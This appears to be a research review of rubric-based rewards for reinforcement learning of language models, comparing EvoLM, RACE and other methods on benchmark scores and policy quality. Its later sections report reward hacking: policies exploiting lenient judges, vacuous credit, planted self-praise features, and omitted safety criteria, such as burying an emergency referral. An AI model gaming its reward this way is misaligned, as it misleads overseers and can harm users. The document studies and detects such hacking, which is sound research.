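To test a rubric generator on RewardBench 2, Li and colleagues had it write a rubric for each prompt and had a judge score the responses with that rubric. The judge was Qwen3-1.7B for most of the methods below, but Rubric-ARM has its own judge.

| Source of the reward | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | Policy, average of twelve tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-RM-V2, a scalar reward model | 86.4 | 80.8 | 59.7 |
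| Rubric-ARM | 56.1 | 51.5 | 67.5 |
| Generator trained before the policy, on inferred-question pairs | 47.2 | 48.6 | 68.0 |
| Generator trained before the policy, on rubric-conditioned pairs | 46.0 | 42.2 | 68.3 |
| EvoLM | 46.0 | 44.4 | 69.3 |
| RLCER | 45.0 | 49.2 | 66.7 |
| Fixed rubrics from GPT-4.1 | 36.6 | 41.3 | 66.7 |
| Fixed rubrics from untrained Qwen3-8B | 26.2 | 36.6 | 67.5 |

In the EvoLM paper, Skywork-RM-V2 had by far the highest score on RewardBench 2 but trained the weakest policy. EvoLM's rubrics scored 40 points lower and trained the strongest. The paper's abstract gives relative differences, which are larger than the differences in points. EvoLM's rubrics scored 25.7% (9.4 points) higher than GPT-4.1's on RewardBench 2. EvoLM's policy scored 3.9% (2.6 points) higher than the one trained with GPT-4.1's rubrics and 16% (9.6 points) higher than the one trained with Skywork-RM-V2.

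A rubric generator's benchmark score also depends heavily on the judge. Rubrics from the same EvoLM generator score 62.4 on RewardBench 2 with Qwen3-8B as the judge, instead of 46.0. JudgeBench results are even less stable. Chen and colleagues, who developed RACE, report an average of 32.2 for EvoLM's rubrics with the 1.7B judge, 12 points below the figure in the table. Most of the rubrics score under 50% on JudgeBench, where scoring each response at random would get about half the pairs right. This is probably because the small judge often gives both responses the same score, which counts as an error.

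Li and colleagues make a similar comparison between training the generator before the policy and training the two together. They write that the first approach had the higher benchmark score (47.2 against 46.0) and the worse policy (68.3 against 69.3), but its two figures come from different runs. The run that scored 47.2 on the benchmark produced a policy that scored 68.0, and the run with the 68.3 policy had the same benchmark score as EvoLM. Given the number of prompts in each domain, a RewardBench 2 average near 46 is uncertain by nearly three points either way, so a gap of 1.2 points is little evidence of a real difference.

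That leaves the scalar model as the main evidence that a high score can go with a bad policy. Across the eight rewards in the table, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and policy quality is −0.80. Without Skywork-RM-V2 it is +0.25. (These correlations, and the others for EvoLM and RACE below, are calculated from the published averages.)

### Why the scalar model's policy was weak

Skywork-RM-V2 differs from the rubrics in much more than benchmark score. It outputs an unbounded number with many decimal places, whereas the 1.7B judge returns a score between 0 and 1 and often gives several responses the same score. A scalar model almost never produces exact ties, so EvoLM's filter for tied groups would discard almost nothing. The policy would then train on nearly every group, including those whose responses are equally good, which would expose it to the oversensitivity that Viswanathan and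 colleagues describe.

The reward model's lineage may matter too. Some Skywork-V2 models are built on Llama and others on Qwen3, and Malik and colleagues found that most of the possible gain was lost when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages. Li and colleagues don't name the base model. They also describe the reward model's training data inconsistently, calling the model off-the-shelf and general-purpose in the main text but "trained on the same preference data" in the appendix.

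Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the EvoLM paper also doesn't make clear whether the reward models scored that reasoning or only the final answers. The IFEval test in this suite checks the reasoning too, as Chen and colleagues point out, which is why EvoLM's policy scores only 37.7 there. If the training rewards also covered the reasoning, Skywork-RM-V2 had to score long drafts full of false starts, unlike the finished answers in ordinary preference data. A judge with a rubric might handle such drafts better, since it can look for what each criterion names.

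Li and colleagues attribute the weak policy to overoptimization. To show this, they would need the reward and task scores at several points during training, but they publish only final scores. They also don't report Qwen3-8B's score before training, so the 59.7 could come from a policy that got worse or from one that improved less than the others.

The individual tasks suggest that it got worse.

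| Task | Scalar model's policy | EvoLM's policy | Range for the other rubric-trained policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.6 | 95.8 | 94.0–96.0 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 94.3 | 94.5 | 92.2–94.7 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 66.2 | 68.5 | 58.4–68.6 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 47.9 | 86.2 | 58.7–80.5 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 56.4 | 82.3 | 69.1–84.3 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 54.9 | 67.6 | 62.5–71.7 |
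| AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 28.3 | 42.2 | 34.7–45.9 |

On ZebraLogic, every rubric-trained policy except RLCER's scored between 81.9 and 84.3, although their rubrics came from very different sources. The simplest explanation is that Qwen3-8B started near that level and rubric training left it there, in which case the scalar model's policy lost about 25 points. That policy did not fall behind on every benchmark. It is level with EvoLM's on GSM8K and MATH and 2.3 points behind on MBPP+, but 38 points behind on HumanEval+, which also tests short Python programs. If the policy had become worse at programming, it should do badly on both programming tests. Its outputs may instead have changed in a way that breaks one test's answer extraction, such as by including text around the code or reaching the length limit before finishing.

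HumanEval+ and ZebraLogic together account for more than half of the 9.6-point gap. Overoptimization could explain a loss concentrated in this way, since a policy can learn a style that the reward model scores highly but that does badly on the tests. The cause could also be a mismatch between this reward model and this set-up that another scalar model might not have had. The five Skywork-V2 models that Shang and colleagues tested were middling teachers when ArmoRM was the true reward. Separating the effect of the kind of reward from that of its benchmark score would require running EvoLM's training with several scalar models that have different scores.

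### Nineteen variants of EvoLM

Li and colleagues also tested many variants of EvoLM's design, measuring the rubrics and the policy for each. These runs are a better test than the main comparison because the rewards are all of the same kind and the policies start from the same model. Their summary table has 19 distinct variants, excluding runs with other base models.

| What they varied | Variants | RewardBench 2 | Policy | Policy of the variant with the highest RewardBench 2 score | Best policy apart from the main run's |
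|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and reward for the generator | 4 | 37.2–46.0 | 66.9–69.5 | 69.3 | 69.5 |
| Steps in each phase (2 to 100) | 5 | 44.5–48.5 | 67.9–69.3 | 68.7 | 68.7 |
| One shared model or two | 2 | 46.0–48.4 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| Source of the response pairs | 5 | 45.6–49.3 | 67.8–69.3 | 67.8 | 68.9 |
| Size of the judge (0.6B to 14B) | 5 | 22.1–67.6 | 66.5–69.3 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
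| Age of the earlier response in a pair | 3 | 46.0–48.8 | 68.6–69.3 | 68.6 | 68.9 |

The main run (46.0 on RewardBench 2, policy score 69.3) belongs to all six groups, so the variant counts add up to more than 19.

The paper states that the variant with the highest RewardBench 2 score did not produce the best policy in any group of ablations, but there are two exceptions. The version with two separate models has the higher benchmark score of its pair and ties for the best policy. In the comparison of base models, which is not in the table above, Qwen3-8B has both the highest benchmark score and the best policy. This second exception is weak evidence, since the three base models differ greatly in ability.

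The claim holds in the other five groups, but mostly because of the main run, which has the best policy in four of them and is within 0.2 points of the best in the fifth. If chance raised its policy result by a point, the main run would beat the variant with the highest benchmark score in several groups, and those wins would not be evidence about benchmarks. Without the main run, the result reverses in two groups. Among the other phase lengths, 100 steps gives both the highest benchmark score and the best policy, and among the other judges, the 14B judge gives both.

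Across all 19 variants, rather than only the winners, the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and policy quality is −0.06, with a 95% interval of −0.50 to 0.41. The appendix has six more variants, one with a 32B judge and five that combine the scores of five small judges. Adding them changes the correlation to +0.02.

This appears to rule out a strong positive relationship, such as the 0.87 correlation Malik and colleagues found for best-of-N sampling, but the variants aren't well suited to detecting one. In four of the six groups, the benchmark scores differ by less than five points, not much more than the sampling error of a single score. Most of the variation comes from changing the judge. A larger judge applies any rubric more accurately, so it affects the benchmark score in a different way from improving the rubrics. Among the 15 variants that share the 1.7B judge, the correlation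 is +0.33, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.72, which is compatible with no relationship and also with a fairly strong one.

### What a three-point range can show

The 19 policy variants score between 66.5 and 69.5, with a standard deviation of 0.85. Differences this small could be noise from the random seed, and Li and colleagues report no repeated runs. If repeating a run with a different seed typically changed its score by 0.6 points, half of the variance among the variants would be noise, and even a perfect relationship with the benchmark would appear as a correlation of about 0.7. If the typical change were 0.85 points, all of the variance would be noise, and the correlation would be close to zero regardless of the true relationship.

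Chen and colleagues reran EvoLM's schedule with their own software. Their policy averaged 61.0 on GSM8K, MMLU, IFEval, PopQA and GPQA, compared with 60.7 for the original. This close agreement suggests that the result is reproducible, but these five tasks are among those with steadier scores.

HumanEval+ scores are much less stable. Li and colleagues' ablations vary the generator's reward, the number of models, the judge size and the age of the earlier response. Across the 12 distinct variants (including the 32B judge), HumanEval+ scores range from 71.9 to 88.8 and have a correlation of 0.89 with the average over all twelve benchmarks. A 17-point difference on HumanEval+ changes that average by 1.4 points, nearly half the gap between the best and worst variants. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, and nobody has explained why rubrics for a broad mixture of prompts should affect it so much more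 than MATH.

HumanEval+ also accounts for 2.3 points of EvoLM's 2.6-point lead over GPT-4.1's rubrics. EvoLM's policy scores 86.2 on that test, and the policy trained with GPT-4.1's rubrics scores 58.7. On the other eleven tasks together, EvoLM leads by 0.3 points.

Other results suggest more directly that rubric quality hardly affected these policies. The best policy of any variant (69.5) came from a run in which the generator got a reward of 1 when the judge ranked the pair correctly and 0 otherwise, with no reward for format. By the end of that run, only 23% of its rubrics had a valid format. (*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, apparently another version of the same work, uses this kind of binary reward as its main method.) The judge is a language model and can probably make sense of some invalid rubrics, but a run with so many of them seems unlikely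 to have produced a better reward. With the 0.6B judge, the RewardBench 2 score was 22.1, below the 25% expected from guessing on most of the benchmark, yet the policy still reached 67.9.

The policies may have learned something useful from the rewards that RewardBench 2 doesn't measure. Or Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained extensively on reasoning and instructions, may have scored around 68 before this training, so that none of the rewards changed it much. The score before training would help to decide between these explanations. Without it, Li and colleagues' description of policy quality as "remarkably robust" to most design choices could mean either that many versions of the method work or that none of them has much effect on these tests.

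The results are still useful in practice because they show that raising the benchmark score from 22 to 68 with a larger judge brought no visible improvement on these tasks. A developer who picked the highest-scoring variant, the 14B judge, would have ended up with a policy only 0.5 points below the best. The plateau in EvoLM is much like the one in the PPO study by Malik and colleagues, except that it extends down to rewards that fail the benchmark.

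### Seven variants of RACE

Chen and colleagues repeat the argument about Skywork-RM-V2, but they took its results from the EvoLM paper, so this isn't independent confirmation. Their new evidence comes from ablations of RACE, which sorts groups of responses by how informative their rewards are and switches phases when the rewards saturate.

| Version of RACE | RewardBench 2 | Policy, average of eight tasks |
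|---|---|---|
| Full method | 49.2 | 73.0 |
| The policy trains on all groups, informative or not | 48.7 | 70.8 |
| The generator trains on random pairs instead of pairs from failed rubrics | 47.9 | 71.4 |
| Thresholds stay at their starting values | 47.1 | 72.1 |
| Phases have random lengths | 45.3 | 71.4 |
| The only sorting is a filter for identical rewards | 45.1 | 70.9 |
| Phases last 50 steps each | 44.3 | 71.3 |

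Here the full method has both the highest benchmark score and the best policy, the opposite of the pattern in the EvoLM paper. The correlation between benchmark score and policy quality is +0.46, but with seven variants the interval runs from −0.45 to 0.90. The correlation also depends entirely on the full method, since it is zero among the six reduced versions.

The second row shows why a benchmark score can miss a real change. When the policy trains on all groups, the generator still learns from the same kind of pairs, so its rubrics score almost as well as in the full method. If the 2.2-point drop in policy quality is real, it comes from how the policy uses the rewards, which no test of the rubrics could detect. Reward benchmarks also can't measure how phase length and the choice of prompts affect policy quality in any adaptive method.

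The drop may not be real. RACE's headline result averages three runs, without a published spread, and all six reduced versions score between 70.8 and 72.1. Small changes to the settings have an effect of the same size. The average fell to 71.4 when Chen and colleagues cut the share of groups that RACE tries to set aside from 20% to 10%, and also when they shortened the target phases. In the first of these runs, BBH dropped from 72.3 to 63.8, which accounts for about two thirds of the total loss. Either RACE is very sensitive to its settings, which would be a problem for anyone who wants to use it, or BBH varies a lot between runs, as HumanEval+ does for EvoLM.

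The two sets of ablations don't really conflict, because each is too small and noisy to show whether better benchmark scores go with better policies among similar rubric generators.

### Agreement with expert rubrics

If RewardBench 2 is a poor guide, another fixed test might work better. Li and colleagues suggest checking whether a generator's rubrics rank responses in the same order as expert rubrics. They took questions from HealthBench and ResearchQA, which include expert rubrics, and collected responses from DR Tulu at different stages of its training. GPT-4.1 graded the responses with the expert rubrics to establish the reference order. The 1.7B judge then scored the same responses with each generator's rubrics.

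| Rubrics from | HealthBench pairs in the right order | ResearchQA pairs in the right order | RewardBench 2 | Policy, average of twelve tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLM | 58.4% | 59.3% | 46.0 | 69.3 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 57.2% | 26.2 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.5% | 51.0% | 36.6 | 66.7 |

Ranking the three generators by agreement with the experts gives the same order as ranking them by policy quality, while RewardBench 2 reverses the lower two. A random ordering of three generators would match one time in six, and the lower two are only half a point apart on HealthBench. Measuring agreement on these responses is still sensible, because they come from a model at different points in its own training and so are more like the responses a reward has to distinguish during a run.

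EvoLM's rubrics were also useful for training other policies. Using rubrics from the frozen generator, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to an average score of 65.2, compared with 64.4 for GPT-4.1's rubrics, and Llama-3.1-8B to 46.9, compared with 45.7. In both cases, the better policy came from EvoLM's generator, which also scored higher on RewardBench 2 and on agreement with experts. These results also weaken the claim that EvoLM's rubrics work because they adapt to one particular policy, since neither new policy influenced them.

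### Small judges and accurate judges

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied only the judge. Every policy started from Qwen3-4B-Base and trained on the same science questions with the same GRPO settings, using fixed rubrics that came with the dataset. In EvoLM, a different judge leads the generator to learn different rubrics, so the effects of the judge and the rubrics are hard to separate.

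Xie and colleagues compared two main ways of getting a judgment out of a Qwen3 model. A generative judge writes "yes" or "no" for each criterion. A probe is a small linear classifier that takes the model's internal activations after it has processed the question, the response and one criterion, and outputs the probability that the response meets the criterion. They left the Qwen3 models unchanged and trained only the probes, using GPT-4o's verdicts as labels.

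Their fixed test has 1,500 science questions with two responses each, one a reference answer and the other by Qwen3-4B. They reserved 300 of the questions, with 600 responses and 4,518 decisions about single criteria, for the final test. They measured performance by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to the criteria a response meets and those it misses. On the final test, the 1.7B model scored 0.835 with a probe on its activations but only 0.443 as a generative judge, so the activations contain information about the criteria that its written verdicts lack.

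They then used five of the judges as rewards. GPT-4o graded the trained policies against the rubrics.

| Judge used as the reward | Macro-F1 on fixed responses | Policy's rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.232 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B generative judge | 0.609 | 0.594 |

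The judge that was most accurate on fixed responses produced the worst of the five policies. The 8B generative judge was far less accurate than the 8B probe but produced a much better policy. Unlike the EvoLM results, this experiment includes a score before training, which shows that all five rewards improved the policy a great deal. The gap between the policies trained with the 1.7B and 8B probes is a third of the better policy's total gain, so this experiment leaves much more to explain than EvoLM's ablations do.

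Xie and colleagues offer reward variance as a possible explanation. The larger probes gave the policy's responses more saturated scores, which left smaller differences within each group for GRPO to learn from. The fixed test can't detect this because it converts each probability into a yes or no. Suppose three responses all meet a criterion, but some more fully than others. One probe gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and a more confident one gives them 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. With a cutoff of 0.5, both probes classify all three correctly. But the reward uses the probabilities directly, so the confident probe gives the three responses almost the same reward, and any noise has a larger relative effect.

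This fits Razin and colleagues' argument that an accurate reward model with low variance can train policies poorly. It isn't a controlled test of that argument, because the probes differ in size and in the mistakes they make as well as in the variance of their scores. Rescaling the 8B probe's scores, or making the classifier less confident, would show whether low variance was the cause.

The accuracy figures also aren't for exactly the judges that supplied the rewards. For training, Xie and colleagues refitted the 1.7B probe on a separate set of 500 responses. The original 1.7B probe's accuracy fell from 0.835 to 0.741 on a larger set of 1,200 responses, half of them written by other models (Mistral and OLMo). A probe's accuracy could differ again on responses from a policy that changes throughout training.

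GPT-4o supplied both the labels for training the probes and the final grades, which may favor the probes over the generative judge. This doesn't explain why the smaller probe beat the larger ones, since all of them were trained on GPT-4o's labels. Members of the research team also compared 100 pairs of responses without knowing which policy wrote which, and in 72 they preferred the policy trained with the 1.7B probe to the untrained model. That policy also scored higher than the untrained model on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, 38.8% against 33.5%. Both checks confirm that training helped, but neither compares the 1.7B probe's policy with the 8B probe's, so the ranking of the judges depends on GPT-4o's grades alone.

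In both this study and EvoLM, a 1.7B judge trained the best policy among the judge sizes tested, but the explanations differ. Li and colleagues suggest that larger judges tolerate vague criteria, which puts less pressure on the generator to write precise ones. That can't apply to fixed rubrics. Saturation doesn't obviously explain EvoLM's results either, because the 4B judge trained the worst policy and the 14B judge's policy came within 0.3 points of the best. For now, the agreement on 1.7B may be a coincidence. The difference in computing time is easier to establish. By the checkpoint that Xie and colleagues compared, judging had taken 2.3 hours of computing time with the 1.7B probe and 25 hours with the 8B generative judge.

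## How policies exploit fixed and changing criteria

Most of the comparisons so far scored each policy once, after training. A single score can't show whether a policy was still improving when its run ended or had been getting worse for hundreds of steps. Several 2026 studies scored the policy every 20 or 25 steps, using both the judge that supplied the reward and a stronger judge that had no influence on training. If the reward judge's score keeps rising while the stronger judge's score falls, the policy is probably exploiting the reward.

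### Rewards that rise while quality falls

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with fixed rubrics. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. At every checkpoint, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same responses on the same criteria. The main measure is

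exploitation rate = Σ w_k N_k J_k / Σ w_k N_k

where the sums cover all criteria of all test prompts. N_k is 1 if the training judge credits criterion k now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and J_k is 1 if all three panel members reject it. The rate is therefore the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel considers wrong.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Part of the rise could come from random judging errors, which make up more of the new credit once the policy has little left to learn. But the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, did get worse on HealthBench. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the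 last checkpoint.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake the judge made. In 36% of cases the response met only part of a compound criterion, in 35% the judge inferred something the response never stated, and in 29% it accepted loosely related content. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

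*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same split between judges with Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the stronger judge. On HealthBench-Hard, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31% near step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. After training on science rubrics, the stronger judge's score on ResearchQA fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600. A constant bias in either judge can't make the two curves move in opposite directions, but errors in the stronger judge that change along with the policy could. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the curves alone don't rule this out.

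### Exploiting the rubric instead of the judge

An accurate judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of three models compare the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to its starting model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when judging without one. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

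The likely reason is that criteria that require something to be present carried 90% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried less than 9%. It's much easier to list the facts a response should include than all the ways it could mislead. This evidence is correlational, and each setting had only one training run.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the criteria. When Qwen3-4B was trained on a weighted sum of medical criteria, its score on HealthBench's criteria for each case rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria held out from training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The held-out criteria include, for example, whether an emergency referral is stated clearly. In one response, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

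The incentive was visible before training. Editing the starting model's answers to name one more concrete item, without analyzing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the critical recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A policy can therefore omit its most important advice and still increase its reward by naming another item without analyzing it.

Grouping the same criteria and giving credit only when a response met every criterion in a group recovered about a third of the loss on the held-out criteria. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it. The paper's full method also gives each group a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the response does something such as delaying urgent care. This method scored 36.8, better than 26.0 but still far below the untrained model.

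Comparing responses without a rubric isn't a reliable measure of quality either, because judges can disagree widely. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1% and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. Both judges preferred the trained policy for writing and dialogue, so rubric training doesn't always lead judges to favor the untrained model.

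### A rubric reward that collapsed

In those runs, the training reward stayed high while quality fell. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which the reward itself fell. They trained an image model to show a person wearing a chosen garment and used GPT-5-mini as the judge. One version of the reward used a rubric written for each pair of photographs. Another asked the judge to count errors internally and return a score for each of five aspects, such as garment placement and lighting.

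The rubric reward peaked near iteration 40 and ended the run 0.160 below its starting level, while the error-counting reward ended 0.018 above its own. The judge failed 11% of rubric items at the start, 3% near the peak, 15% at iteration 60 and 19% at the end. Ikezogwo and colleagues conclude that the judge gave different verdicts on images of similar quality. The images may also have become worse, and rejudging a fixed set of them would have separated the two explanations.

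The contrast between the two rewards is less clear than it looks. The error-counting reward is calibrated, meaning that each image's score is measured against the median of its group, so its average should stay near the middle of the scale whether or not the images improve. The uncalibrated scores for all five aspects peaked near iteration 40, and the realism score was back at its starting level by iteration 60. A separate count of errors, weighted by severity, also rose slightly after iteration 40 with both rewards. Error counting was still the better reward here, with a lower count than the rubric (4.80 against 5.06 at iteration 40), but it didn't prevent the decline.

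The timing and shape of this collapse probably don't carry over to text, because the image model trained on a few prompts at a time and judging a picture differs from checking a written claim. The weakness of the rubrics is more general. In one group that the paper examines, 19 of the 37 items were generic checks that every image passed. Many different images are acceptable for one prompt, so quality depends on avoiding errors, as it partly does in a medical answer.

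### When exploitation begins

In an ordinary run, nobody knows in advance which flaw in the reward the policy will exploit, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known one. Their reward was a normal judge's score plus 0.5 if the response contained a chosen irrelevant feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, for eight runs in total.

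The policy exploited the flaw in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It started sooner if the feature already tended to appear in successful responses. Wang and colleagues measured this tendency over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, the odds that a successful response has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. The rank correlation between this ratio and the starting step, calculated from their six published pairs of values, is −0.83. They suggest that in the other two runs the feature was too rare for the policy to discover in time.

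The policy that earned extra reward for praising itself scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the planted flaw. But a judge-based comparison can fail to detect this decline in quality. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy from the other dataset scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 scored by the policy trained without the flaw.

The researchers planted the flaw and chose how much reward it earned, so the figure of six runs out of eight doesn't estimate how often rubric training fails. Mahmoud and colleagues likewise included a weak judge on purpose. Researchers can use records like these to identify when a failure occurred and which criteria were behind it, but they would need a representative sample of ordinary training runs to estimate how common failure is.

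They can also help a developer decide when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They sample responses o from the policy with the rubric C in its instructions, then calculate how likely the same policy is to write them without the rubric:

gap = average per token of [ log π(o|x) − log π(o|x, C) ]

The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being prompted to. Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it was no help in deciding when to stop. However, the gap can't be used to find what a rubric omits, because both the gap and the panel's score depend on the rubric.

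### Vacuous credit

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, study cases in which the judge credits a response for something it doesn't contain at all, which they call vacuous credit. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge marks the criterion as met. The amount of reward that a response gains this way is

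v(x, y) = (1/P) Σ_k w_k m_k e_k

Here m_k is 1 if the judge credits criterion k, e_k is 1 if the required content is completely missing, and P is the total credit available. The sum covers only criteria that require specific information or a specific action.

To test how much judges' verdicts depend on content, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied the criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Deleting the essential content therefore lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate of giving credit by only 11 points more than deleting generic statements did.

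One such error can make training reinforce a response it should discourage. Suppose four responses score 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.3 of the first score is vacuous credit. GRPO gives the first response an advantage of +1.51. With the correct score of 0.4, its advantage would be −1.41. But vacuous credit can't fully explain why reward and quality drift apart, because Fan and Yoon found it throughout training and don't report a clear increase.

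### Evidence, paired prompts and shifting weights

MetaRubric changes both the scoring and the criteria. The judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest score becomes the credit for that criterion. The same judge gives all three scores, so this helps only if the narrower questions make it more careful. On some tasks, a small model also answers multiple-choice questions about the case using only the response, and its accuracy adds to the reward.

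Each training prompt has a variant with one relevant fact changed, such as a patient's age of 60 instead of 40. Each version has its own rubric, so a response generic enough for either patient misses the criteria that depend on age.

After each stage of training, MetaRubric moves weight toward the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often. Criteria form groups by importance and by how they change between paired prompts. The weight of a criterion with base weight ω in group g is

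w = ω · exp(τ_g), with τ_g ← τ_g + η(L_g − L̄)

where L_g is the group's failure rate, L̄ is the average over groups, and η sets the size of the change. Limits on τ_g keep an optional criterion from outweighing a mandatory one. The method also rewrites ambiguous criteria.

With three base models, MetaRubric scored 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points higher than GRPO with a static judge on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, but the best of the other training algorithms came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of it. On HealthBench-Hard with Qwen3-4B, MetaRubric scored 13.0 and Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, scored 13.3. Each result comes from one run.

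Removing the evidence checks from the Qwen3-4B run lowered the HealthBench-Hard score by 1.2 points. Freezing the criteria and weights lowered it by 3.2, to about 9.9. Ordinary GRPO scored 10.6, so the rest of the method didn't help by itself in this run. A new policy trained on MetaRubric's final criteria, fixed throughout, scored only 9.0. In contrast, AMARIS's final criteria preserved nearly all of its gain. The timing of revisions may matter more when they follow one policy's current errors, but single runs can't establish that.

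### Mistaking drift or irrelevant differences for quality

Changing the criteria can remove a shortcut the policy has learned, but the process that changes them can also go wrong. EvoLM's main run, for example, treated the policy's newer responses as better than its older ones. In the science run by Yang and colleagues, that assumption would have been wrong on average after about step 200, when the stronger judge's score began to fall by roughly five points per 100 steps. A generator trained on pairs labeled this way would learn to write criteria that favor the shortcut, and the policy would then use it more.

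This is an inference from a run with fixed criteria. EvoLM's final policy did well on task benchmarks, and adaptive criteria might have prevented the decline. One safeguard is to require outside evidence that the preferred response is better, as RLCER does with verified answers. Without verified answers, a developer could stop using pairs that treat the newer response as better when a held-out judge's score starts to fall.

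Even when the preferred response is better, it also differs from the other one in many ways that don't matter, and these differences can easily mislead a model that writes criteria. Wang and colleagues found that in one dataset, responses containing the planted words were slightly more likely to be good (an odds ratio of 1.09), although the words had nothing to do with quality. Yang and colleagues also tested POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate a group's responses, and it did worse than leaving the weights unchanged. That is only one comparison, but it is a reason not to assume that a criterion is valuable because it separates responses well.

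### Criteria that become too easy

If the model that revises a rubric sees mostly the current policy's responses, it may rewrite the requirements to fit what the policy already does. In RLCER's control run, criteria became easier to meet when the generator earned reward only for correct format. Fan and Yoon recognize this risk and allow revisions to clarify a requirement but not change it. MetaRubric accepts a revision only if it brings the judge closer to a reference panel on held-out responses and a separate review confirms that the meaning is unchanged. During training it revised 45% of the HealthBench criteria, whose average length rose from 41 to 46 words. Longer criteria aren't necessarily stricter, so these figures don't show whether the safeguard worked.

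In *SkillRubric*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) can use firmer evidence because they train agents on tasks with a fixed test of success. They alternate between revising the agent's written guidance and revising the rubric that scores its intermediate steps. To test new guidance, they freeze the policy and compare its results under the old and new versions. To test a new rubric, they apply both rubrics to the same recorded attempts. They accept the new one only if it agrees better with the known outcomes and the improvement doesn't come from relaxing all its criteria.

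The last condition is necessary because a rubric that passes every attempt could otherwise replace a stricter one. If 70% of attempts succeed, the rubric that passes everything agrees with the outcomes 70% of the time, so it would replace a stricter rubric that agrees 65% of the time. Jiang and colleagues also keep the outcome as a separate part of the reward, so a bad rubric never determines the whole reward. Open-ended tasks usually have no known outcome, and for these a held-out judge is the closest substitute, though it has blind spots too.

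### New criteria with the same judge

Rubric Dropout is close to a direct test of changing the criteria while keeping the judge fixed. At each step, Yang and colleagues randomly left out about 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria, so the policy couldn't rely on any one of them. If two criteria measure the same thing, dropping half at random removes both only about a quarter of the time. A second version therefore dropped similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

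On ResearchQA, dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. From its peak to step 600, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points with the full rubric, 18.0 with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%. Both dropout runs ended near 53%, below the full-rubric run's peak of 67.5% around step 200, so stopping that run early would have helped more than dropout did.

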